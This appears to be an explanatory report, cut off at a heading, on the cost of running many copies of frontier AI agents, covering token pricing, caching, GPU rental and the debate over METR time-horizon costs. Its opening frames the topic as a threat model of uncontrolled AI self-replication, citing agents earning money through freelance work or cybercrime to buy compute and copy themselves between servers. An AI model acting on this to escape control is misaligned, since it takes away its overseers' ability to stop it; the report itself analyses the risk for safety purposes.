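# The cost of renting computing power to run many copies of a frontier AI model

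## What a copy of an AI model is and what running it consumes

A frontier AI model is one of the most capable AI systems of its time. In 2026, these are large language models, programs that read and write text, including computer code and commands to other software. They run on specialised hardware, and users pay either for the hardware or for the amount of text the model processes. This cost matters in AI safety because it affects how many copies of itself an AI system outside anyone's control could run if it had to pay for its own computing.

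An early form of the question appears in *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks* (2023), which proposed tests for "autonomous replication and adaptation", an ability that includes earning money, for example through freelance work or cybercrime, and spending it on more computing power. The worry was that a system with years of running time and thousands or millions of copies could put its earnings into still more copies, or into training a better successor. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) has since demonstrated part of this scenario in the laboratory, showing that freely downloadable models can copy themselves from one test server to another without human help. Making a copy costs almost nothing because it is a file transfer, but running it costs money every hour.

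### One set of weights, many copies

A trained model consists mostly of its weights, the numbers that training adjusts and that stay fixed afterwards. GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Zhipu, has 753 billion weights. *Inference Economics of Enterprise Coding Agents* (Peng, Lin and Lee, 2026), a study of the model's use at the Taiwanese manufacturer Pegatron, reports that they took up about 465 gigabytes even when compressed.

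A copy here means one session of a model working on its own task with its own memory. A second copy rarely needs a second set of weights, because the weights do not change while the model runs. A server loads them once and uses them for every session it hosts. *FlashAccel* (2026), a paper on AI hardware, makes the same distinction between the weights, which all requests share, and working memory, which is separate for each request. A thousand copies therefore need a thousand working memories but far fewer than a thousand sets of weights or servers. Because many copies can share a server, switching it off can stop them all at once.

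Companies already routinely run many copies of a model together. An agent is a copy that works through a task by itself, using tools for steps such as running a program, opening a file or searching the web, and reading the results. Anthropic reports on its *Claude Fable 5.2* page that its most capable public model can direct more than a thousand subordinate agents on one project.

### Tokens, cache and GPU memory

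Language models handle text in tokens, which average about three quarters of an English word, and developers bill by the token. OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, charges business customers three rates, which differ because of how the model runs. New text the model reads (input) has one rate, text it has already processed (cached input) has a much lower one, and text it writes (output) has the highest.

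Reading is fast because the model takes in all the new tokens in a single step. *Efficient Agentic LLM Serving over SSD-based Sparse KV Storage* (2026) explains that writing is slow because the model produces one token per step and each step depends on the one before. At every step the chip has to fetch the weights from memory again, and it does little arithmetic with them before the next fetch. Operators get around this by batching, which means serving many sessions at the same time so that one fetch of the weights yields a token for each of them. Because the sessions share each fetch, a copy on a busy server is much cheaper than a copy with a server to itself.

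A model's context is the text it works from when it writes. For an agent, this includes the instructions, everything it has written so far and every tool result. The agent's software resends all of this with each call to the model, so the server caches intermediate results from earlier calls to avoid processing the same text again. According to *Bursts That Outlast Themselves* (2026), a call with a context of about 21,600 tokens needs roughly 0.15 seconds of reading if the cache is still there and 2 seconds if it is gone, and the gap widens as the session gets longer.

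Each session's cache takes up memory on the chips that run the model. These chips are GPUs (graphics processors, which do many calculations in parallel), and each has a fixed amount of fast memory; the H100, which Nvidia introduced in 2022, has 80 gigabytes. The weights occupy part of this memory, and the sessions' caches share the rest. *CacheWise* (Tiwari, Peter and colleagues, 2026) recorded researchers' sessions with Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code and found that half of them lasted more than 36 minutes and that caches grew as the sessions went on. When the memory is full, the server has to drop one session's cache to make room for another's, and later recompute it or fetch it from slower storage.

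The size of a session's cache varies greatly by model. Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta released in 2024, stores about 500 kilobytes for each token of context, according to *Understanding Bottlenecks for Efficiently Serving LLM Inference With KV Offloading* (2026). At 150,000 tokens, one session takes 75 gigabytes, nearly all the memory of an H100. Newer designs store much less, but at long contexts the cache can still be as large as the weights or larger, as *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026) notes, and batching does not shrink it. *Exploring the Potential of Ultra-Low-Bit Inference on LLM Accelerators* (2026) concludes that the caches limit how many sessions can run at once, and so how far batching can lower the cost of each.

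### Two ways to pay

The simpler way to run a copy is to buy tokens through an API, which lets customers pay to use a developer's model without having its weights. The developer owns or rents the GPUs, keeps them busy with other customers' work and bills the buyer for tokens. The buyer needs an account and a way to pay. The developer limits how many tokens the buyer can use per minute and can close the account.

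The alternative is to rent GPUs from a cloud company and run the model on them. The renter pays by the GPU-hour, the use of one GPU for one hour, whether the GPU is busy or idle. How heavily the GPUs are used can therefore decide which option is cheaper. Peng and colleagues followed one developer who worked for 28 days with Claude Opus through Anthropic's API and then for 28 days with GLM on Pegatron's own GPUs. The API cost $0.57 per million tokens, thanks to caching, while the developer's share of the company hardware cost $2.83. The hardware could become the cheaper option if its GPUs were busier, because its cost would be spread over more tokens.

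Running a model on rented GPUs also requires its weights, which the developers of the leading closed models do not release. Renters are therefore limited to open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, finds that the best of these have trailed the closed frontier by an average of four months since January 2026 on its combined index of capabilities. The lag in cyber skills is somewhat longer, at six to seven months in an October 2026 comparison on Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page and four to seven months in an analysis by the UK's AI Security Institute that Semafor covered in *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026).

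A few months can matter in practice. At Pegatron, 75 percent of the developer's code changes in the GLM period were repairs, compared with 46 percent in the Claude period. The comparison covers only one developer and had no random assignment. The agent software also changed along with the model, so the model alone may not account for the difference.

Unless someone leaks or steals a closed model's weights, only its developer and the companies the developer permits to host it can run it. An uncontrolled AI system that rents its own GPUs must therefore be either a leaked or stolen closed model or an open-weight model, which would be somewhat behind the frontier.

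Both ways of paying lead to a price per agent-hour, where an agent-hour is one agent running without pause for one hour of clock time. The bill for a year is then:

yearly bill = copies × hours × price per agent-hour

A year has 8,760 hours, so each dollar on the price of an agent-hour adds $8,760 a year for one copy and $8.76 billion for a million copies. The price itself comes from a different calculation in each case:

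API price per agent-hour = (cached tokens × cached rate) + (new tokens × input rate) + (written tokens × output rate)

GPU price per agent-hour = number of GPUs × price per GPU-hour ÷ number of agents sharing them

Some developers add a fourth item to the API bill, which *System Optimizations for Cost-Efficient Agent Harnesses* (2026) lists as the cache write. This is a surcharge for storing new text so that later calls can read it at the cached rate.

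### The reference agent

The formulas require token counts, which vary widely between agents, so this report compares prices using an imaginary reference agent. In one hour, the agent writes 180,000 tokens, at 50 a second, and makes 100 calls to the model. Each call re-reads 150,000 cached tokens and takes in 5,000 new ones, for an hourly total of 15 million cached tokens and 500,000 new ones.

The best check on these numbers is *TraceLab* (Zhu, Jacob and colleagues, 2026), which collected logs of 357,161 calls from 43 developers using Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex in their daily work between September 2025 and June 2026. For most of the time that a session was open, the agent was waiting for its human user, which an unsupervised agent would not have to do. Excluding this waiting leaves 2,783 hours of activity. Dividing the totals by these hours gives a workload close to the reference agent's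 in most respects.

| Per hour of activity | Reference agent | Developers' agents in Zhu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Calls to the model | 100 | 128 |
| Cached tokens per call | 150,000 | 147,000 |
| Cached tokens re-read | 15 million | 18.9 million |
| New tokens | 500,000 | 840,000 |
| Tokens written | 180,000 | 67,000 |

The large discrepancy is in how much the models write. Tools took up about 60 percent of the active time in the logs, and a model writes nothing while it waits for a test to finish or a page to load. During the remaining time, the models produced about 45 tokens a second. Fifty tokens a second is therefore a fair writing speed, but the reference agent leaves out the time most real agents spend waiting.

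The reference agent gets 96.8 percent of its input tokens from the cache, which may be slightly pessimistic for an agent that works without human interruptions. When a user goes away to think, the server often drops the session's cache, and the whole context counts as new text on the next call. In the logs, 95.7 percent of input tokens across all calls came from the cache, compared with 97.5 percent for calls that directly followed a tool result.

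These deviations roughly cancel out in dollar terms. At Zhu and colleagues' list prices, the logged work cost about $14.50 per active hour, and the reference agent would cost about $15 at the Claude Opus rates in the same list. Re-reading the cache made up 59.5 percent of the developers' costs, and writing output only 11.2 percent. Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, likewise found that input drives the cost of coding agents even with caching. An error in the assumed context length can therefore change an API bill more than the same percentage error in writing speed.

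Context length varies widely. *Bursts That Outlast Themselves* analysed public benchmark runs in which agents fixing single software bugs reached only 16,000 to 40,000 tokens. The developer at Pegatron, whose model accepted up to a million tokens, averaged about 477,000 cached tokens, 3,400 new input tokens and 630 output tokens per call. Agents on short tasks would cost much less than the same number of reference agents, and agents that kept very long histories could cost considerably more.

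### Clock time and human work

An agent-hour measures how long an agent runs, and how much human work the agent does in that time is very uncertain. Epoch AI estimated this in two ways in October 2025, in a calculation it called speculative. The first used software tasks from METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, and assumed that GPT-5 needed 100,000 to 1 million tokens for a task that takes a person an hour. On that assumption, the reference agent, which writes 180,000 tokens an hour, would do between 11 minutes and 1 hour 48 minutes of human work per hour. The second estimated that people think at 380 words a minute, or about 30,000 tokens an hour, which means the same agent would do the equivalent of six hours of human thinking per hour.

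GPT-5 is also an old model by now, and a newer one may need more or fewer tokens for the same task. There is also little reason to expect a stable rate for any single model. Bai and colleagues ran eight models on 500 software problems that experts had sorted by how long a professional would need, and these ratings predicted token use only weakly. About 7 percent of the problems rated at under 15 minutes used more tokens than the average problem rated at over an hour. When the same model attempted the same problem four times, the most expensive run typically used about twice as many tokens as the cheapest, and the extra tokens often went into opening and editing the same files again.

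## One hour of a frontier agent at API prices

AI developers publish their API prices per million tokens, so anyone can work out the cost of an hour of the reference agent. In early December 2026, that hour costs about $15 with Anthropic's best public model and from about $1 to $30 with other leading models.

### What the developers charge

Anthropic's *Pricing* page lists Claude Fable 5.2 at $8 per million input tokens, $40 per million output tokens and $0.20 per million cached tokens. Writing new text to the cache costs $10 per million tokens if the text stays there for five minutes and $16 if it stays for an hour. An agent needs nearly all its new text in the cache, so $10 is the relevant price for its new input.

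OpenAI charges the same $8 and $40 for GPT-6.2 Astra, its newest top model. Its cached tokens cost $0.40, twice Anthropic's price, but its $10 cache write lasts 30 minutes. The older GPT-6 Astra is still available at $10 and $50, with cached tokens at $1.

*Google Gemini 4 Carbon is now publicly available* (Franzen, 2026) describes Gemini 4 Carbon as Google's most capable model. Google sold it at half price until the end of November. Since December 1, it has cost $4 and $20, with no extra charge for writing to the cache, according to Google Cloud's *Cost of building and deploying AI models in Agent Platform*.

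Anthropic and OpenAI also sell cheaper models one step below their best. Claude Opus 5.5 costs half as much as Fable 5.2 for input and output, and OpenAI's Sol models cost a quarter as much as GPT-6.2 Astra. OpenAI no longer includes GPT-6 Sol on its API list, but still includes it on a published rate card for business customers.

Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, is one of the strongest open-weight models. Willison (2026), in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*, gave its API price at launch in October as $2 and $10. Moonshot had not yet released the weights then, but anyone can now download them from its *Kimi-K3.1-Pro* page. TrustList's *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, an entry in a software directory, lists the five-minute cache write at $2, the same as ordinary input. DeepSeek V4 Pro, another Chinese open-weight model, is much cheaper. DeepSeek's *Models & Pricing* page lists one price for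 weekday peak hours and half that price for the rest of the week.

| US dollars per million tokens | Input | Cache write | Cached read | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 8 | 10 | 0.20 | 40 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 8 | 10 | 0.40 | 40 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 10 | 12.50 | 1.00 | 50 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4 | 5 | 0.20 | 20 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 4 | no extra charge | 0.20 | 20 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 2 | not listed | 0.20 | 10 |
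| GPT-6.2 Sol | 2 | 2.50 | 0.10 | 10 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 2 | 2 | 0.20 | 10 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro (peak) | 1.32 | no extra charge | 0.044 | 3.96 |

### The bill for the reference agent

With Fable 5.2, an hour of the reference agent costs:

- 180,000 written tokens at $40 per million: $7.20
- 15 million cached tokens at $0.20 per million: $3.00
- 500,000 new tokens at $10 per million: $5.00

The total is $15.20 an hour, or about $133,000 for a year without pause. The same calculation gives these bills for the other models:

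| US dollars | Output | Cached reads | New input | Total per hour | Total per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 9.00 | 15.00 | 6.25 | 30.25 | 265,000 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 7.20 | 6.00 | 5.00 | 18.20 | 159,000 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 7.20 | 3.00 | 5.00 | 15.20 | 133,000 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 3.60 | 3.00 | 2.50 | 9.10 | 80,000 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 3.60 | 3.00 | 2.00 | 8.60 | 75,000 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 1.80 | 3.00 | 1.00 | 5.80 | 51,000 |
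| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 1.80 | 3.00 | 1.00 | 5.80 | 51,000 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.80 | 1.50 | 1.25 | 4.55 | 40,000 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro (weekly average) | 0.43 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 1.23 | 11,000 |

The DeepSeek figures are for an agent that runs around the clock, so 35 of the week's 168 hours are billed at the peak price. The total for GPT-6 Sol would be $6.05 with the 25 percent surcharge that OpenAI applies to cache writes on its other models.

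These bills are for a fixed number of tokens. A cheaper model may need more tokens, or more attempts, to finish the same job, so a lower hourly bill does not necessarily mean a lower cost for the finished work.

The developers' agents that Zhu and colleagues logged in real use would have cost about $14.90 per active hour at Fable 5.2's prices, which supports the figure of about $15. The method also reproduces the $0.57 per million tokens that Peng and colleagues reported, when applied to the Pegatron developer's average call at the prices Anthropic charged for its recent Opus models until Opus 5.5 ($5 per million input tokens and $25 per million output tokens).

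Anthropic's pricing page gives a hypothetical hour-long coding session with Opus 5.5 that costs $0.58, or $0.43 with caching, including $0.08 for hosting. The reference agent would cost $9.10 an hour with the same model. Anthropic's session has only 50,000 input tokens, whereas the reference agent sends 15.5 million, mostly by resending the same text.

### What caching saves

Without a cache, all 15.5 million of the reference agent's input tokens would be charged at the full input price. With Fable 5.2, the input would cost $124 and the output would bring the total to $131 an hour, almost nine times the price with caching. A year at that rate would cost about $1.15 million.

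The difference is so large because only 5,000 of the 155,000 tokens in each call are new. On average, the model receives each token once as new input and then 30 more times as part of the history. A million new tokens would eventually cost 31 × $8 = $248 without caching, but with caching they cost $10 the first time and $0.20 for each of the 30 repeats, or $16 in total.

The saving from caching depends on the developer's price for cached tokens. Cached tokens cost one fortieth as much as ordinary input tokens with Fable 5.2, and one tenth as much with GPT-6 Astra. Without caching, GPT-6 Astra would cost $164 an hour, 5.4 times its price with caching. Even with caching, half of its bill is for re-reading earlier text.

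API customers pay nothing for tokens while an agent waits for a program to finish, so an agent that was idle for half the hour and used half the tokens would cost $7.60 with Fable 5.2. But if a wait lasts more than five minutes, the cache expires and the next call has to store the whole 155,000-token context again, which raises that call's input cost from $0.08 to $1.55. Ten such lapses in an hour would roughly double the reference agent's bill. One-hour cache storage would add $3 an hour, which is worthwhile for an agent that would otherwise lose its cache at least three times an hour.

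### Longer contexts

For each extra 100,000 tokens of context, the reference agent would pay another $2 an hour with Fable 5.2 and $10 with GPT-6 Astra.

GPT-6 Astra also has a surcharge for long prompts. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* page, once a call exceeds 272,000 input tokens, input and cache prices double and output prices rise by half for the whole call. Anthropic has no such surcharge on Fable 5.2, which accepts up to a million tokens. If the reference agent kept about 477,000 tokens in context, as the developer at Pegatron did, it would cost about $22 an hour with Fable 5.2 and $121 with GPT-6 Astra.

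Shortening the context saves little with Fable 5.2 because its cached tokens are so cheap. Cutting the reference agent's history from 150,000 tokens to 30,000 would lower the bill only from $15.20 to $12.80. With this model, an error in the assumed writing speed changes the result more than the same percentage error in context length, while with GPT-6 Astra the error in context length changes it more.

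### Slower and faster service

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google offer a 50 percent discount for batch processing, in which the customer submits many requests together and collects the answers later. The discount would lower the reference agent's cost with Fable 5.2 to $7.60 an hour if its cache lasted between requests.

Batch processing suits many independent requests, such as documents to classify. An agent usually needs the answer to one call before it can make the next, so each delay holds up the rest of its work. Its cache can also expire during the wait. If all 100 calls arrived after the cache had expired, the batch price would be about $66, more than four times the normal price with caching. Storing the cache for an hour would reduce this to $9.10, provided each answer came back within the hour.

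OpenAI also discounts GPT-6.2 Astra requests by 30 percent if it can take up to two hours to complete them, and by 40 percent if it can take up to eight hours. If every call took the full two hours, the reference agent's 100 calls would take more than eight days. The agent would also need OpenAI's 12-hour cache storage, at $20 per million tokens, and the total would fall only from $18.20 to about $16.20. Someone with many copies and no deadline could accept the wait, but the copies would do far less each day.

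Flex processing is more useful to an agent than batch processing because requests don't have to be batched. It halves the price in return for slower and less reliable answers, which would cut the reference agent's hour to about $4.30 with Gemini 4 Carbon and $15 with GPT-6 Astra. However, OpenAI is winding down its flex service and does not offer it for GPT-6.2 Astra.

Buyers can also pay for speed. Anthropic's fast mode doubles Fable 5.2's prices and produces output up to 2.5 times as fast. An agent that worked 2.5 times as fast would use 2.5 times as many tokens per hour, so an hour could cost as much as $76. The same work would cost twice as much as in standard mode, because it would use the same number of tokens at double the price. OpenAI's fast mode also doubles the price. OpenAI's fastest service for GPT-6.2 Astra costs three times the standard price until the end of February 2027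 and six times from March.

### Extra charges and account limits

Most other charges are small. Anthropic and OpenAI both charge $10 per 1,000 web searches, so 50 searches an hour would add $0.50, plus the cost of the tokens used to read the results. Keeping all processing in the United States adds 10 percent to Anthropic's token prices, which would raise the Fable 5.2 total to $16.72. Large customers may pay less than the list price, because Anthropic negotiates volume discounts case by case.

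Account limits matter more to someone who wants many copies. OpenAI's highest standard tier allows 40 million GPT-6 Astra tokens a minute. The reference agent uses about 261,000, so one account could run about 150 agents if cached tokens count towards the limit. DeepSeek allows 500 simultaneous requests to V4 Pro. Running thousands of copies would therefore take many accounts or an agreement with the developer.

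### The price of the best model

List prices for the best models both fell and rose during 2025 and 2026. Anthropic charged $15 per million input tokens and $75 per million output tokens for Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, and cut the price by two thirds with Opus 4.5 that November. Its more capable Fable 5 cost twice as much as Opus 4.5. Anthropic's *Claude Model Pricing* (2026), a price list from August 31, includes Fable 5 and its successor, Fable 5.1.

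| Model | Input and output price | Cached price | Reference agent-hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | $15 and $75 | $1.50 | $45.38 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | $5 and $25 | $0.50 | $15.13 |
| Claude Fable 5 | $10 and $50 | $1.00 | $30.25 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | $10 and $50 | $0.25 | $19.00 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | $8 and $40 | $0.20 | $15.20 |

Input and output prices were the same for Fable 5 and Fable 5.1, but Anthropic cut the price of cached tokens by three quarters, and the reference agent became 37 percent cheaper.

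Anthropic's best public model is somewhat more expensive for the same text than it was in late 2025, even though an agent-hour in the table costs almost the same with Opus 4.5 and Fable 5.2. Since Claude 4.7, Claude models have split the same text into about 30 percent more tokens than before. Text that cost $15.13 to process with Opus 4.5 would therefore cost nearly $20 with Fable 5.2.

OpenAI's top price has risen much more. The reference agent would cost about $6 an hour with GPT-5.2, which came out in December 2025 and costs $1.75 per million input tokens and $14 per million output tokens. The hourly cost rose to about $30 with GPT-6 Astra, then fell to about $18 with GPT-6.2 Astra.

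The increase was smaller at Google. Gemini 3.1 Pro costs $2 and $12 for prompts of up to 200,000 tokens, or about $6.20 for the reference agent. Google also charges by the hour to store the cache, which would add about $0.70. An agent-hour on Gemini 4 Carbon cost $4.30 during the introductory period and rose to $8.60 when the price doubled on December 1 (Faisal, 2026, *Google Doubles Gemini 4 Argon and Carbon Prices as Introductory Rates End*).

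### The price of a fixed level of ability

The price of matching an earlier model has fallen much more clearly. At the end of August 2026, Anthropic's price list included Fable 5.1, which cost $19 for the reference agent's hour. By late October, Anthropic was selling Opus 5.5, which costs $9.10 for the same hour. Opus 5.5 beat Fable 5.1 on nearly every test in a comparison Anthropic published alongside Fable 5.2. It scored 45.5 percent against 32.4 percent on FrontierCode, a coding test, and 21.3 percent against 17.9 percent on the Remote Labor Index, a test of paid freelance projects. The cost of an agent-hour at roughly Fable 5.1's level therefore halved in less than two months.

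Kimi's prices fell by a similar proportion. Kimi K3 cost $3 and $15, with cached tokens at $0.30, on Moonshot AI's earlier price list, and its successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, is a third cheaper on all three. *Kimi最大迷思是，它什么都想要，但卡是有限的* (2026), an article from the Chinese business news site Huxiu, reports that Kimi's score on an index of ability from the testing company Artificial Analysis also rose from about 44 to 55. GPT-6 Astra had 53 when Willison compared the scores in October, although the reference agent costs five times as much to run on Astra as on Kimi.

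Part of this price advantage may disappear because Kimi K3.1 Pro writes a lot. Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3.1 Pro* page reports that it used 150 million output tokens to complete the index, compared with a median of 87 million for similar models. At that ratio, its price per output token must be about 40 percent lower for the output to cost the same.

The cheapest capable models cost far less still. Yotta Labs (2026), a company that sells access to AI models, lists off-peak prices for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash of $0.15 for input, $0.60 for output and $0.003 for cached tokens. At those prices, the reference agent would cost $0.23 an hour, about one twenty-fifth of its price with Kimi K3.1 Pro. Huxiu reports a 16-fold difference, but it compares the price of a million input tokens plus a million output tokens and leaves out cached tokens, for which the prices differ most.

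Buyers seem to be moving towards such models. EconoTimes' *Paid AI Model Use Climbed 79% as Average Prices Fell in November* (2026) reports that the average price paid per token fell by 39 percent from October to November, while spending rose by 8 percent. The article gives no source for its data. It also reports higher use of two cheap models, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and Tencent's Hy4 Flash. A shift towards cheap models can lower the average price even if no developer changes its prices.

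The price of a single model can rise. DeepSeek once sold V4 Pro for $0.435 per million input tokens and $0.87 per million output tokens, with cached tokens at less than half a cent per million. At those prices, the reference agent would have cost about $0.43 an hour, compared with $1.23 now. Someone who rents GPUs to run an open-weight model depends on the price of the hardware rather than the price of tokens.

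## The cost of an hour of finished work: the dispute over METR's data

An agent can spend $15 on tokens in an hour without finishing anything. Comparing its cost with a wage therefore requires dividing that cost by the hours of human work the agent replaces. The best data for this come from METR, but two analyses of them in 2025 and 2026 reached opposite conclusions about whether AI work is getting more expensive.

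### How METR measures a time horizon

A model's 50 percent time horizon is how long a skilled human takes to do the tasks that the model completes half the time. Kwa, West and colleagues introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), and METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the current procedure. METR pays professionals to do tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and averages the times of those who succeed. It then runs each model six times on every task and fits a curve that predicts the model's chance of success from the human time. The horizon is the human time at which the curve crosses 50 percent.

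GPT-5, released in August 2025, had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. It worked for less time than that, because agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. Of the tasks that take an expert 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest.

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that time horizons double about every 3.6 months and that public models now reach up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks.

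METR counts something as a long task only if nobody can easily split it into independent pieces. A thousand one-hour maths problems are a one-hour task done a thousand times. A thousand copies of a model could do them all at once, but that does not by itself let a model with a two-hour horizon finish a project that takes a person months.

### Ord's reading of the cost chart

In *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* (2025), the philosopher Toby Ord asked what these longer tasks cost per hour. He defines a model's hourly cost as the cost of completing a task at its 50 percent horizon, divided by the time a person needs for that task. If tasks become three times as long and cost three times as much, the hourly cost stays the same. If costs grow faster than task length, METR's trend would partly reflect higher spending. Ord compares the result to Formula 1, which shows what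 is possible but not what is practical.

METR told Ord that its total spending on each model would not answer the question, because it runs models until more tokens stop helping, and sometimes far beyond that point. Ord therefore used a chart on METR's GPT-5 page that shows the horizon each model reaches as spending per task rises. Both axes are logarithmic.

He first drew lines of constant hourly cost. A one-hour horizon for $10, a two-hour horizon for $20 and a four-hour horizon for $40 all lie on the same line. On this kind of chart, every line has a slope of 1, and lines for lower rates are further to the left.

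He then found the cheapest line that each model's curve touches, and he calls the point of contact the sweet spot. Spending 10 percent more lengthens the horizon by more than 10 percent just before that point and by less than 10 percent just after it.

Finally, Ord defined a saturation point where each curve flattens out. At this point the slope has fallen to one tenth, so 10 percent more money buys only 1 percent more horizon. He acknowledges that the choice of one tenth is somewhat arbitrary. He could not use the end of each curve because METR had run some models much further into the flat part than others.

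At their sweet spots, the models cost from $0.40 an hour for Grok 4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet to $40 an hour for OpenAI's o3. A human software engineer costs $120 an hour. The models cost far more near their limits. Grok 4 costs $13 an hour at the start of its plateau, and GPT-5 rises from about $13 an hour on 45-minute tasks to $120 an hour on two-hour tasks. At its full horizon of 1.5 hours, o3 costs $350 an hour, or $525 for a task that it fails half the time.

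Models with longer horizons tended to have higher hourly costs, both at the sweet spot and at the saturation point. Ord considered this moderate evidence that hourly costs are rising exponentially, and expected practical use of agents to fall further behind METR's trend.

Ord acknowledged that the expensive models were OpenAI's and that METR had only estimated their prices, using those of the older o1. He thought the true costs could be several times lower and warned against relying on the comparison with human wages. A later METR chart, which counts tokens instead of dollars, supports his suspicion because the gap between OpenAI's reasoning models and the others is smaller there. It also shows the same link between long horizons and high token use. However, Ord had only a few models, and he did not plot their costs against their release dates or calculate a trend line.

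### The reply from individual runs

*Most recent progress probably isn't from unsustainable inference scaling*, a blog post by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, points out that the bill for running a model can rise for two reasons. The model may be doing longer tasks, which would also cost more if a human did them, or it may be using more computing power relative to what a human would cost for the same task. Only the second makes AI labour less competitive.

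A longer reply to Ord, published on the same blog in 2026, tests this with METR's public records of individual runs. It divides the cost of a successful run by the cost of having a person do the same task. For each model, it takes the median of this ratio over completed tasks whose length was within roughly a quarter of the model's horizon. The median was about 3 percent for the frontier models of the time, and it had not risen from one generation to the next. At the $120 an hour in Ord's chart, 3 percent is $3.60 per hour of human work.

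The author also worked out how fast horizons would have grown if nobody had been willing to pay much. This calculation uses one curve for the chance that a model completes a task of a given length and another for the chance that a successful run stays under a spending cap:

chance of affordable success = chance of success × chance that a success costs less than the cap

The affordable horizon is the longest task for which this chance is at least 50 percent. Since 2024 it has doubled every 3.0 to 3.3 months, even with spending capped at 1/32 of the human cost, or $3.75 for an hour of work that a person would do for $120. The strictest caps exclude some models altogether, but enough recent ones qualify to maintain this growth rate.

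### Why the estimates for GPT-5 differ so much

The author mainly objects that Ord divides the wrong amount of money by the horizon. The cost axis of METR's chart shows the spending limit for each task, and most tasks cost much less. METR fits its curve to tasks of every length, so raising the limit can lengthen the horizon by letting the model finish a few tasks much longer than the horizon. Ord's method can therefore divide a budget large enough for a four-hour task by a horizon of 1.6 hours.

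In the author's data, GPT-5 needed a spending limit of more than $10 per task to reach a horizon of one to two hours, but its median successful run on tasks of that length cost $1.29. Across all the models, the author found that Ord's method gives $5 to $59 an hour, which is 9 to 64 times the median for successful runs near the horizon. An error that varies this much between models could easily produce a false trend.

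The objection is correct, since customers pay for the tokens a run uses, not for the limit. But it explains the smaller part of the disagreement about GPT-5. Ord's $120 an hour on two-hour tasks implies a limit of $240. In the author's data, a limit of about $10 is enough for a two-hour horizon, so Ord's method would give about $5 an hour. Most of that 24-fold difference probably comes from the o1 prices in the old chart, though METR has also revised its horizon estimates since. Replacing the limit with the $1.29 that a typical success costs lowers the rate by a further factor of about six, to about $0.86 an hour, if the typical task takes a person 1.5 hours.

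The reply's prices are also approximate. METR's records mostly give only the total number of tokens in a run, so the author multiplied that total by the average of the model's input and output prices. The author compared this shortcut with the exact costs of a few tasks and found it reasonable. For the reference agent with Claude Fable 5.2, the shortcut gives $16.32 an hour if each token is counted once, close to the $15.20 from the full calculation, but $376 if every re-reading of cached text is counted too.

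### The cost of failed attempts

The 3 percent figure covers only runs that succeeded. At a model's 50 percent horizon, about half of all runs fail, and the customer pays for those as well. In a July note on ways to measure ability, METR (2026) describes a measure that includes them, which Erol and colleagues proposed in 2025 as "cost-of-pass":

cost per finished task = cost per attempt ÷ chance of success

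If failures cost as much as successes, the ratio doubles to 6 percent. Failures may cost more, because a stuck agent can continue until its budget runs out. Suppose GPT-5 succeeds half the time, and an attempt costs $1.29 when it succeeds and $10 when it fails. Each finished task then costs an average of $11.29, or about $7.50 per hour of human work. This is nearly nine times the cost when only successes are counted, but still far below an engineer's wage.

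In the reply, including failed runs raised the median ratio for o1-preview, o1 and o3, which are expensive to run even when they fail. The ratio hardly changed for most other models, and there was still no upward trend. But a median can hide a few very expensive runs, and a customer with thousands of tasks pays for those runs too.

Successful runs may also be unusually cheap, because among tasks that take people equally long, a model probably succeeds more often on those that need fewer tokens. The author accepts this and puts more weight on the trend than on the 3 percent figure. The problem should be smaller at the 80 percent horizon, where models complete most tasks. Ratios there were also well below 1, with no upward trend.

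Retrying a failed task does not always help. The cost-of-pass formula gives the right answer for repeated attempts only if every attempt has the same chance of success, but GPT-5 failed all six runs on about a third of the tasks near its horizon. For example, a model might face three equally expensive tasks and always complete the first, complete the second half the time and never complete the third. With one attempt at each, it needs two attempts per finished task on average. If it tries each task up to ten times before giving up, it makes about 13 attempts and finishes two tasks, or 6.5 attempts per finished task. To retry, the model also has to recognise its failures, which is easy on METR's tasks because they have automatic scoring, but much paid work has none.

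Failures matter even more on tasks longer than the horizon. If every hour of human work in a task carries the same risk of failure, the chance of success halves with each additional horizon length:

cost per hour of finished work = cost per hour of attempted work × 2^(task length ÷ horizon)

If each attempt by an agent costs 3 percent of the human price, a completed task would then cost 6 percent of that price at the agent's horizon, 12 percent at twice the horizon and 96 percent at five times. Halving the price of tokens would extend the range of task lengths at which the agent is cheaper than a person by only one horizon length, whereas doubling the horizon would double the range. Real tasks need not follow this formula, but it illustrates why cheap tokens cannot make up for a short horizon.

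Differences in scaffolds, the software that gives a model its tools and manages its calls, make costs harder to compare between models. METR chooses a scaffold for each model, and the reply found no data that held the scaffold constant. The reply argues that scaffolds would have to change costs severalfold to affect the trend noticeably. METR's absolute cost figures could be too high, because its agents try to complete the task, not to save money.

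### How reliable the human hours are

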